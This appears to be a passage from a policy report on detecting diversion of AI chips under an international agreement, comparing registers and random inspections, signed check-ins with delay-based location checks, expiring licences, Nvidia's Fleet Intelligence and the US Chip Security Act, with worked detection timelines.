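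The technical part of the argument is well supported. The identifier has been part of an industry standard since 2013, and web browsers already rely on Merkle trees to check public logs of website certificates. But Cankaya gives no direct evidence that TSMC has a complete archive. His title claims that it "most definitely" has one, while the text says that it has the archive and the identifiers "in all likelihood" and that he would be surprised if it didn't. His guess is reasonable, because a fab needs such records to trace faults. TSMC could settle the question by confirming which chips have identifiers and how long it keeps the records.

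The fingerprint also wouldn't reveal records that were already false when TSMC published it. If TSMC had left some chips out, the fingerprint would still match the incomplete list. Cankaya considers this far-fetched, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and then stop whistleblowers from exposing it. He also notes that a record of what TSMC made doesn't show where the chips went. He points to a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs a chip's identifier when it hands the chip over. These signatures would trace chips from the fab's list to the site's.

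### What the draft agreement would require

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules for putting chips into declared sites. Article V covers existing chips and Article VI covers new ones.

Article V covers any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount 16 H100s have. The memory limit covers large collections of slow chips with plenty of memory. Chips form a set if they are in the same place, work together on a task or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be covered, but two would be exempt because they are exactly at the limit.

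Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many and partly because a smaller limit would be harder to enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They accept that the limit might need to fall to eight.

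Governments would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find all covered sets of chips, move them into declared sites and submit a register. This assumes that a first count of existing chips is possible. The register would include the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, and their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". If an entry had no identifier, inspectors could only check the total. Governments would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

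Anyone planning to move chips would have to notify the agreement's technical body at least 14 days ahead and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the move, and for international transfers both governments would agree on the route and handover with the technical body. The chip balance would then use a list of approved shipments, rather than an estimate, for chips in transit. However, the balance would need chain-of-custody records for every transfer, and under the draft the technical body "may" require them but does not have to.

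Broken, surplus and retired chips would count as working chips until the technical body had arranged certification of their destruction. Owners couldn't destroy chips without oversight, and couldn't salvage or sell parts without permission. Without these rules, a government could report 1,000 good chips as broken, throw away 1,000 empty packages and keep the chips.

Under Article VI, monitoring of new chips would begin at fabrication and continue until they were installed at a declared site. A plant that the technical body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. Scher and colleagues note that China has its own emerging supply chain, which already makes some notable AI chips. A register based only on TSMC's records would miss those chips, so monitoring would have to cover other manufacturers too.

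The draft also leaves a gap in the balance because sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents can stay outside declared sites. Governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone combines these sets. Scher and colleagues decided against registering each of these chips because they expect few to remain once the larger sets are on the register. But a government could explain away 1,000 missing chips by claiming that it had sold them to 63 buyers, none of whom had more than 16. To check that claim, inspectors would need a list of the buyers, and the balance would need another term for exempt chips.

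### How much depends on the register

Other proposals use registers and random inspections for somewhat different purposes. Shavit's proposal mainly aims to find out whether a known chip took part in a forbidden training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, and owners would either let them into the data centre or send the chips to a neutral site. The inspector would check the chip's serial number, which would also show that the owner hadn't secretly sold it, then examine its activity log and look for tampering.

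Shavit's sample sizes are for detecting illegal training runs. An inspector can detect a run from one of its chips only if the chip's log contains a snapshot of the model from that run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of chips in use would save at least one in a month. He estimates that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days. At 1,000 checks a year each, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. These numbers don't apply to a search for missing chips, because an inspector only has to see that a chip isn't there, and the number of checks depends on how many are missing.

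Scher and Thiergart propose something closer to ordinary stocktaking, in which inspectors would visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the chips on the register. If inspectors visited too rarely to notice chips leaving, cameras and controls at the perimeter would be used to detect removals between visits. They rate the register as highly feasible, needing less than a year of development, but expect the start to be hard because nobody has kept a central list of the millions of chips already in use.

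Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard a register of individual chips as helpful but not strictly necessary. In their framework, owners declare large clusters, and verifiers check that no undeclared ones exist. They define "large" as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so the 1,000 chips in the reference case would be below or near the smallest cluster they aim to detect. This difference in scale explains much of the disagreement over whether a register is needed. Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips can rely on declared totals and intelligence reports, but those looking for 1,000 need a list of individual chips to sample from.

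Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheating government will exploit whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. A government could also combine several small violations, such as a modest hidden cluster and some unreported use of declared chips. As one remedy, they suggest setting the limit for each check at half the limit for the whole regime.

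### How many chips inspectors would have to check

If each inspector can make 1,000 checks a year, checking every chip in the reference case once a year would take 1,000 inspectors. A random sample would take far fewer. Suppose inspectors pick 75 chips at random from the register at each of the 40 declared sites, 3,000 in total, and try to find them.

If all 1,000 missing chips came from one site, that site is missing 4% of its 25,000 chips. The chance that all 75 sampled chips are present is 0.96^75, or about 4.7%, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 95.3%.

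If the thief instead took 25 chips from each of the 40 sites, only 0.1% of the chips at each site would be missing. Inspectors at a single site would find a gap about 7% of the time. But the chance that all of the 3,000 chips inspected across the 40 sites are there is 0.999^3,000, or about 5.0%, so the chance of finding at least one gap is still 95%.

The results are nearly the same because the sample contains three missing chips on average in both cases. When the average is three, the chance of finding none is about e^−3, or 5%. Spreading the theft evenly barely helps the thief. If the sites were of different sizes, inspectors would need to sample each in proportion to its size to get the same protection.

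Inspectors have to check many more chips to detect a smaller theft. To have a probability p of finding at least one of M missing chips among N registered ones, they need to check about N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/M)) chips.

| Missing chips | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Checks per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 |
| 100 | 29,500 | about 740 |
| 17 (the smallest covered set of H100s) | 162,000 | about 4,000 |
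| 1 | 950,000 | 23,750 |

Sampling is likely to detect the loss of 1,000 chips, but it is much less likely to detect the loss of one small cluster or the early stages of a slow diversion. If a thief takes 10 chips a day, 100 are missing after ten days, and the 3,000-chip sample has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. At Shavit's rate, three inspectors could check 3,000 chips a year, or twelve could check that many every 90 days to match the register updates.

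The calculation assumes that inspectors choose chips at random. They might prefer to open ten whole servers at each site and check all 80 chips inside, which would be much less work. But if the thief removed 125 servers from one site, each server the inspectors chose there would have a 4% chance of being one of them. The chance of finding a gap would fall from 95% to 34%, even though the inspectors had checked more chips. They would therefore need to pick chips individually and keep their choice secret until the operator could no longer move anything.

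Inspectors would also have to check that the chips are genuine, because smugglers have already shown auditors stand-in servers. A missing chip with a convincing replacement would not be detected as a gap. If half of the missing chips had such replacements, the sample would include 1.5 detectable gaps on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be 78%. If all of them did, the chance would be zero. Inspectors would therefore have to read the identifier from the silicon with their own equipment. An operator could list every chip in the building over its network within minutes, but the inspectors would then be relying on the operator's software.

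Finally, the register has to be correct. A sample drawn from the register can't include a chip that was never on it. Inspectors can partly make up for this by also choosing random rack positions and checking that the chips there are on the register, but this only finds unlisted chips inside declared sites. Mistakes in the register can also cause false alarms. If one entry in every thousand is wrong, for example because a replacement wasn't recorded, the 3,000-chip sample has a 95% chance of finding a gap even if nobody has taken a chip. Baker and colleagues warn that, because of this kind of difficulty, sampling may struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Inspectors who found a gap would have to trace that chip through its custody records, and count the whole site if the records didn't explain it.

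## How would a missed check-in reveal a diverted chip?

With check-ins, inspectors need to travel only when a message is missing or wrong. This works only if an owner can't keep sending valid messages for a chip they have sold or hidden.

### One check-in, step by step

Each chip contains a secret key, and the chip register records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can use it to check signatures made with the secret key, but not to make new ones. A check-in takes four steps.

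1. The verifier's server picks a long random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip as a challenge and notes the time.
2. The chip adds its identity and a fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It signs the whole message with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The verifier looks up the chip's public key in the register, then checks that the signature is valid, that the random number is the right one and that the firmware is an approved version.
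4. The verifier works out how long the reply took and compares this with the chip's registered location.

The chip has to sign a random number that nobody could have predicted, so a valid reply must have been made after the challenge was sent. Without the random number, an owner could record one reply, sell the chip and send the recording every day.

An AI chip usually has no internet connection of its own, so its server has to pass the messages along. The owner controls that server and can block or delay a check-in, but changing even one character of the reply would invalidate the signature. Owners who keep their data centres off the internet for security would have to open at least one connection to the verifier, or all their chips would look diverted.

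### How delay limits distance

GPS may seem the obvious way to locate a chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives two reasons why it is a poor choice: people can fake GPS signals, and the real ones often can't get through the walls of a data centre. The usual alternative is to time the check-in. The verifier places "landmark" servers in known locations around the world, and each landmark measures how long a chip takes to answer it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

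maximum distance = (reply time × speed of light) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space, so each millisecond of delay allows for up to 150 km of distance.

Suppose the register places a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip can be at most 900 km from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip isn't in China. Any reply within about 13 milliseconds would show this. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 km per millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 600 km. A careful verifier would still assume the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, because a cheater could send part of the signal by radio.

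Congestion, network detours and slow processing can only make a chip look further away than it is, so the verifier can repeat the challenge many times and keep the fastest reply. It can also use several landmarks, since the chip must lie within the distance limit set by each one.

The chip's computing time is harder to remove. If signing the message takes 10 milliseconds, the distance limit grows by 1,500 km, which would make the Singapore measurement useless. One solution is for the chip and the verifier to agree on a temporary secret beforehand. The timed reply then needs only a very quick calculation, and the chip can send the slower signature afterward.

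*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, compares several ways of locating chips and finds measuring signal delay the most promising. This method is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS considers it precise enough for export controls, which mostly depend on the country a chip is in. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill of that name, puts the method's median accuracy at about 60 miles (100 km). A signal can travel that far through fibre and back in one millisecond.

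Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that commercial users already rely on the technique and that a demonstration with H100s succeeded. Its source is Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the institute that published the comparison, so this isn't independent confirmation. A demonstration with a cooperative owner also doesn't show how the technique would perform against a smuggler.

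An accuracy of 100 km is less useful for an international agreement than for export controls. If a government moved 1,000 chips to a secret building 50 km away and kept them connected, every reply would arrive on time. The verifier would know that the chips were working and roughly where they were, but not that they had left their registered owner.

### Silence, a wrong location and a duplicate identity

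A check-in can go wrong in three ways, which differ in how strongly they suggest a diversion.

| Signal | What the verifier observes | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No valid reply before the grace period ends | Broken chip, network fault, chip in storage |
| Wrong location | Reply times that don't fit the registered location | Congestion, or a lawful move that nobody recorded |
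| Duplicate identity | Two devices that sign with the same key | An error at the factory |

A smuggler is more likely to cause a missed check-in than any other signal, because the simplest way to hide a chip is to keep it off the internet. A missed check-in is also the least informative signal. The verifier learns which chip is missing and who held it last, but not where it went, and hardware fails often enough that many of the chips missing check-ins will be broken rather than diverted.

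IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse, because nobody has switched them on yet. If someone steals a pallet at this stage, the chips have never checked in, so the verifier can notice only that they missed the deadline for their first check-in. Owners would have to declare any spare chips they store, and inspectors might have to seal the boxes.

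A fast reply to a distant landmark is stronger evidence of a wrong location than a slow reply to a nearby one. Suppose the chip registered in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Hong Kong within 2 milliseconds. It must be within 300 km of Hong Kong, which is about 2,500 km from where it should be, and no network fault could produce that result. If the chip instead takes 40 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, it might be in China or behind a slow connection. The verifier would have to check whether the delay lasted and whether neighbouring chips had it too.

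A smuggler would presumably block the landmark in Hong Kong and try to make it look as if the chip had never left Malaysia. The smuggler could leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur that forwards each challenge to the chip in China and sends back the answer. The signature would be valid, but the detour would add at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The verifier would see a sudden, permanent increase in the delay.

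Duplicate identities appear when someone copies a chip's secret key into another device. If landmark servers in Singapore and Frankfurt each get a valid reply signed with that key within 2 milliseconds, two devices must be using it. The verifier could also spot the copy if each chip kept a running count of the messages it had signed, because the two counts would soon differ. Both tests work only if the original and the copy each answer. If only the copy answers, from the right place, the verifier sees nothing unusual.

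This is why some researchers want to identify the chip by its physical properties instead. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel used small hardware differences to identify individual chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. They have not shown that this works for a million chips, where one mistake per thousand would mean 1,000 wrong identifications in each round.

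### A licence that expires

With the check-ins described so far, a chip that stops checking in keeps working. The verifier raises an alarm, and someone then has to find the chip.

An expiring licence works without a search for the chip. The licence is a short file that names one chip and limits how much work that chip may do. The regulator signs the file, and the chip's firmware checks the signature with the regulator's public key. The chip counts its working time or calculations, and when it reaches the limit, it stops or slows down until its owner loads a new licence. This method, known as offline licensing, also suits data centres with no internet connection, because the owner can load the file from a memory stick.

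In 2024 James Petrie proposed a minimal version that chip designers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. He thought this might take less than a year for chips with certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. He warned that an attacker with physical access could defeat it, although doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult. In 2025 Petrie and several colleagues described a more ambitious system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would put a separate processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would monitor how the owner uses the chip and enforce rules that governments could later change.

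If a thief can't renew a stolen chip's expiring licence, the chip works for at most one licence period. At the speed assumed in the reference case, reaching the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations takes about 11,600 chip-days, meaning 11,600 chips for one day or one chip for 11,600 days.

| Length of licence | Stolen chips needed to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 day | About 11,600 |
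| 7 days | About 1,650 |
| 30 days | About 390 |
| 90 days | About 130 |

With a seven-day licence, the 1,000 diverted chips in the reference case could supply at most 7,000 chip-days, about 60% of what the forbidden run needs, whether the thief takes them all at once or 10 a day. At 10 a day, the thief never has more than 70 working chips. If licences didn't expire, that thief would have enough chip-days for the run around day 48, unless someone found the chips first.

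These figures are based on the assumptions that the thief can't break the licence check and that the regulator renews licences only for chips it can account for. If the regulator sent a new licence to anyone who asked, a smuggler's partner could collect one every week and pass it on. So renewal must require a valid check-in from the right place or an inspection.

Honest owners suffer most when a check-in system fails. If a reporting system breaks down for a day, the verifier gets many false alarms. If a licensing system breaks down for longer than the licences last, data centres stop working. The regulator could prevent this by issuing licences well in advance, but that would also give thieves more time to use stolen chips before the licences expire.

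Licences also give their issuer power over other people's computers, a concern Chinese officials have already raised about American chips. Nvidia similarly argued in August 2025 that kill switches would give hackers a way into its products (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The security concern applies even to an openly documented licence, which isn't the secret backdoor Nvidia described. An attacker who obtained the regulator's signing key could license every stolen chip, and one who blocked renewals could shut down honest owners' chips.

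Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose such a system in 2027. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that his bill would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and that each chip would have to verify the licence before connecting.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

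The closest thing to a working check-in system is Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025. Data centre operators can use it to track the health, temperature and power use of their chips. The operator installs a small open-source program from Nvidia on each server, and the program sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. To check a chip's identity, the service compares cryptographic evidence from the chip with a list of expected values, according to Nvidia's technical introduction.

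Converge Digest's *Nvidia's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin as the supported generations of chips, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, can send readings through Fleet Intelligence but can't yet use it to prove its identity. This is a limit of Fleet Intelligence, since the demonstration that Transformer described relied on the same kind of identity check in H100s.

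The service also estimates locations, using software that Nvidia developed to analyse readings from the chips and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The same article reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. Participation remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

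On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, so that they could show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. By then the service covered more than 100,000 chips, which is a tenth of the imaginary register in the reference case and about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025.

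Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how auditors would confirm locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply. Without a rule about how quickly Nvidia must follow up when a chip stops checking in, the service is more useful for taking inventory than for raising an alarm. An operator who removes a server could say that the program had crashed, and might hear nothing more until the next audit.

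Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. As TecnoAndroid points out, a company can rent computing power in another country without importing any chips. US officials introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would require each covered chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", such as China. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to set this requirement. Rehman considers that far too long and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines in the original bill.

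The Foundation for American Innovation explains that, whatever the tracking method, companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department when they learn that a chip has moved from its approved location. This duty matters as much as the tracking, because an alarm known only to the seller wouldn't help investigators.

The bill would not require expiring licences. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the text should be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the bill postponed stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until officials had studied their feasibility. So if the bill passes, a smuggled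 chip could reveal its location and keep working.

Industry objections fall into two groups, one of which concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access that almost nobody adopted. The comparison is weaker for a check-in than for a kill switch, because a check-in sends a signed identity and some timing information, whereas the Clipper chip gave officials a way to read private conversations. Even so, any new firmware can contain mistakes that hackers could exploit.

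The other objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location methods are brittle and untested at scale, and that owners can easily fake some of them. CSIS points out that the bill as introduced didn't say what should happen if an owner broke the chip's security features or falsified its signals.

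The claim that tracking is infeasible has become harder to defend. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. That is weak evidence, because they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, at least for customers who cooperate. Neither is much evidence that tracking can withstand an owner who is trying to cheat, so the claim is still reasonable in that case.

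The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence package included the bill by 11 November. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to join the final package. Eastland reports that the negotiators had made few changes. Congress has passed the package every year for half a century. If it passes this one in December 2026 and keeps the one-year deadline, the first tracking requirements could arrive as late as the end of 2027.

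### What inspections and signals cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated about $12 million in federal spending between 2026 and 2031. This doesn't include what companies would spend on tracking.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that a software-only, delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET more cautiously describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". The difference may be partly because the institute suggests starting with chips at high risk of diversion, while CSET, in its September 2026 report, recommends a central system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. CSET also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent company to run the landmark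 servers.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET report's three researchers, explains how they compared physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips that owners mail in, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically. They judged each method on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether inspectors could verify the result. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four standards.

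They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what physical inspections and signals would each cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. This suggests the result doesn't depend on one favorable set of assumptions, but all the scenarios come from the same model. If the model overstates how often smuggled chips send a usable signal, for example, running it millions of times wouldn't correct the mistake.

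Infobae's summary of the MIT Technology Review article also reports that signals are the cheapest and hardest to evade of the options the bill allows. Its list includes sworn statements from companies, which were not among Feldgoise's categories. A sworn statement costs almost nothing, and a false one could help prosecutors later, but it gives investigators no new evidence about where the chip is.

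The comparison is about exported chips with many owners, and inspections would cost much less if ownership were consolidated. Suppose a visit to one site costs $10,000, an invented figure. With consolidated ownership, inspectors could take the 3,000-chip sample from the reference case in 40 visits, for $400,000. If 10,000 owners held 100 chips each, inspectors would have to visit about 2,600 owners to take a random sample of the same size, for about $26 million. Signals would cost roughly the same in both cases, because a landmark server can challenge a chip in a small office as cheaply as one in a giant data centre.

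## Which method raises the alarm sooner?

An alarm is of little use once the diverted chips have finished a forbidden training run, so the length of the run sets a deadline for detection. The IAEA similarly bases its timeliness goals on the time needed to build a bomb.

### How long diverted chips need

Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the training limit in their draft treaty.

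| H100-equivalents | Days to 10^24 operations | Days to 10^23 operations | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | 1.2 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | 11.7 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 (two years) | 73 | Year 2 |

The 10^24 limit applies to new models. For models that existed before the agreement, the draft bans further training above 10^23 operations, which the same chips would reach in a tenth of the time. The lower limit matters because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and developers have published many of them for anyone to download. A thief with 1,000 diverted chips could pass the lower limit in about 28 hours.

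The last column shows how long Scher and colleagues expect authorities to take, after the agreement begins, to register clusters of each size. Their timetable roughly follows the deadlines, so the clusters that could break the rules fastest come first. They expect the smallest clusters to take much longer than the 120 days that the treaty text gives governments to register everything.

The times assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". Training in 16-bit arithmetic would take twice as long, or about 23 days for 1,000 chips, because an H100 does half as many 16-bit operations per second. The limits are only proposals, and the draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body change one immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk. If the limit fell tenfold, inspectors would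 have a tenth of the time.

The table is too strict in one way, because it leaves out the time needed to move the chips, install them and connect power and cooling, just as the IAEA's conversion times leave out the time needed to transport nuclear material and assemble the bomb. A thief with an empty data centre ready might need only a few days for this, but one who still had to build it would need far longer. According to Cochran, the IAEA's 2001 rules allowed longer detection goals in countries where inspectors had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity. A chip regime could do the same where inspectors were confident that nobody had an empty data centre ready.

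The table is too generous in another way, because governments need time to respond before the run ends. Inspectors may also miss their deadlines. Roberts writes that the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the resources for many more inspections. Cochran adds that some member countries resisted frequent visits.

### Where the time goes

In reconciliation, the longest delay is usually the wait for the next report. Under the draft treaty, governments update their chip registers at least every 90 days. If a thief takes chips on a random day, the next update is 45 days away on average. A thief who knows the schedule will take them just after an update, to have the full 90 days before the next one.

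Inspectors then have to count the chips and compare the result with the records. Nobody has done this for an international chip register, so nuclear rules are the best guide. Operators have 30 days from the start of a physical inventory to report the results to the IAEA, according to a US Department of Energy presentation (2016). The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, allows 60 days under its rule *Material status reports*. Chips should be quicker because inspectors only have to read identifiers, but the work still takes people. Shavit assumed that an inspector does 1,000 checks a year, or about four per working day, so finishing the 3,000-chip sample in a week would take 150 inspectors. Reading identifiers alone would probably be much faster, because Shavit's checks included examining a chip's activity log.

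Shipping adds further delay. The US rule in *Inventory change reports* (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations) requires the sender of nuclear material to report a transfer by the end of the next working day, but gives the receiver ten days after delivery. Suppose the same rule applied to chips, and a lorry left a factory on 1 March and should arrive on 6 March. The receipt would not be due until 16 March, so a thief who stopped the lorry on the first day would have 15 days before anyone expected it. If the receiver had to report by the day after delivery, the thief would have six days.

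A daily check-in keeps the wait for the next message short, and check-ins could technically be much more frequent. *ESAU* (2026), a proposal for verifying large numbers of small internet-connected devices, notes that Keylime, an existing attestation program, checks each device every two seconds by default. ESAU uses an interval of 30 minutes to an hour for large groups, because a full check takes longer than two seconds when there are many devices and the network is slow.

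More frequent check-ins wouldn't raise the alarm much sooner, because most of the delay comes from the grace period. With a three-day grace period, switching from daily to hourly check-ins brings the average alarm forward by less than half a day. After the grace period, someone still has to decide which silent chips to investigate. They might ask the owner what happened, or check whether other chips in the same rack are silent too.

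The table applies these delays to the reference case, in which someone takes 1,000 chips at once. The half-day for triage is a guess.

| Part of the delay | Quarterly reconciliation | Daily check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next update or message | 45 days on average, 90 at worst | 0.5 days on average, 1 at worst |
| Grace period | None | 3 days |
| Count and comparison, or triage | 30 days | 0.5 days |
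| **Alarm** | **75 days on average, 120 at worst** | **4 days on average, 4.5 at worst** |

The average delay for reconciliation is almost four times the 11.7 days the thief needs for a forbidden run, even without the 30 days of processing. In the worst case, the thief could finish ten such runs before the alarm. Check-ins raise the alarm about a week before the first run could finish.

### Confirming the violation

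An alarm shows that something is wrong, but other governments will probably want proof before they act. Under the draft treaty, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

If the explanation is unconvincing, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the country then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. The whole process takes about six days if the Council decides immediately, but it could take much longer because the Council must agree unanimously and its first members would be the United States and China.

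If a dispersed regime used the same procedure, governments would have confirmation of the theft in the reference case 10 days after it happened on average, and after 10.5 days at worst. The run ends on day 11.7, so they would have only a day or two to stop it. Cochran's complaint that the IAEA's one-month goal leaves diplomats too little time would apply here too.

Confirmation is quicker at declared sites because inspectors already have the right to enter. If they suspect that 1,000 chips have left a site that should hold 25,000, they need to check only 75 chips at random for a 95% chance of finding one missing. Ten inspectors could do that in two days, even at Shavit's rate, once they have a reason to go to that site.

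### Checking a few chips every day

Twelve inspectors working at Shavit's rate could check about 33 random chips every day instead of 3,000 in one round at the end of the quarter. If 1,000 of the million registered chips were missing, they would find the first missing chip after 30 days on average. They would have a 32% chance of finding one before the thief finished the forbidden run.

The same chance applies to thefts of other sizes. The average number of missing chips that inspectors find before the run ends is:

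checks per day × chip-days needed for the run ÷ registered chips

The run needs about 11,700 chip-days, whether the thief uses 1,000 chips for 12 days or 100 chips for 117 days. A smaller theft is harder to find on any one day, but inspectors have more days to look because the thief needs the chips for longer, and the two effects cancel out. Taking chips gradually doesn't help the thief either, as long as every stolen chip starts work immediately.

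For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, inspectors have to find three on average. That requires about 256 checks a day, or 94 inspectors at Shavit's rate, a third of the number the IAEA had in 2021. So physical counts can be fast enough if inspectors make them continuously, but inspectors might not find the first gap until the last day of the run, too late to stop it.

### Cameras, seals and gates

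Nuclear inspectors don't rely on the accounts for speed either. The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has two parts. For the quantity part, inspectors check whether a bomb's worth of material has gone missing over an accounting period. For the timeliness part, they make extra checks during the year to look for abrupt diversion.

A chip regime could divide the work in the same way. Article VII of the draft treaty allows resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at declared sites. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide. Forty sites with 35 cameras each would need about as many cameras as the IAEA has.

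The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of certain missile plants continuously for up to 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes X-ray them, without entering the plant. Checking for chips would be more intrusive, because an H100 fits in a backpack. Guards would have to search bags as well as lorries, and would need a list of approved shipments to let through.

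A gate check can raise an alarm before the thief has left the site. The delay for cameras and seals depends on how often someone looks at the data. If inspectors collected the recordings once a month, the alarm could come a month late, too late to stop a 12-day run. If they reviewed the data every day, the alarm would come within a day, and a two-day count would confirm the theft by the third day, a week sooner than the check-in regime would.

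This speed comes from the cameras and gate checks. Without them, an alarm at the same 40 sites with the same records would take 75 days on average. Inspectors still need the ledger, because they can't tell that chips are missing unless they know which ones should be there. It would also eventually reveal a theft that the cameras missed.

Cameras, like check-ins, can stop working for innocent reasons, so inspectors would have to decide how long to wait before visiting a site whose cameras had stopped. Visiting is reasonable when there are only 40 sites, particularly if inspectors live nearby, but it would be much harder to send someone to each of 10,000 owners. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

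### Taking ten chips a day

In the slow version of the reference case, the thief takes 10 chips a day and by about day 48 has enough computing for the forbidden run. If the theft starts just after a quarterly update, the thief finishes about six weeks before the next one.

The first ten chips would miss their check-ins and raise an alarm by about day 4. Ten missed check-ins among a million chips may not look important, and how seriously the verifier takes them depends on how many chips fail in an ordinary week. But the verifier has time to investigate. If it took 30 days to establish that the chips were stolen, the thief would have 300 chips by then but would have done less than 40% of the computing for the run.

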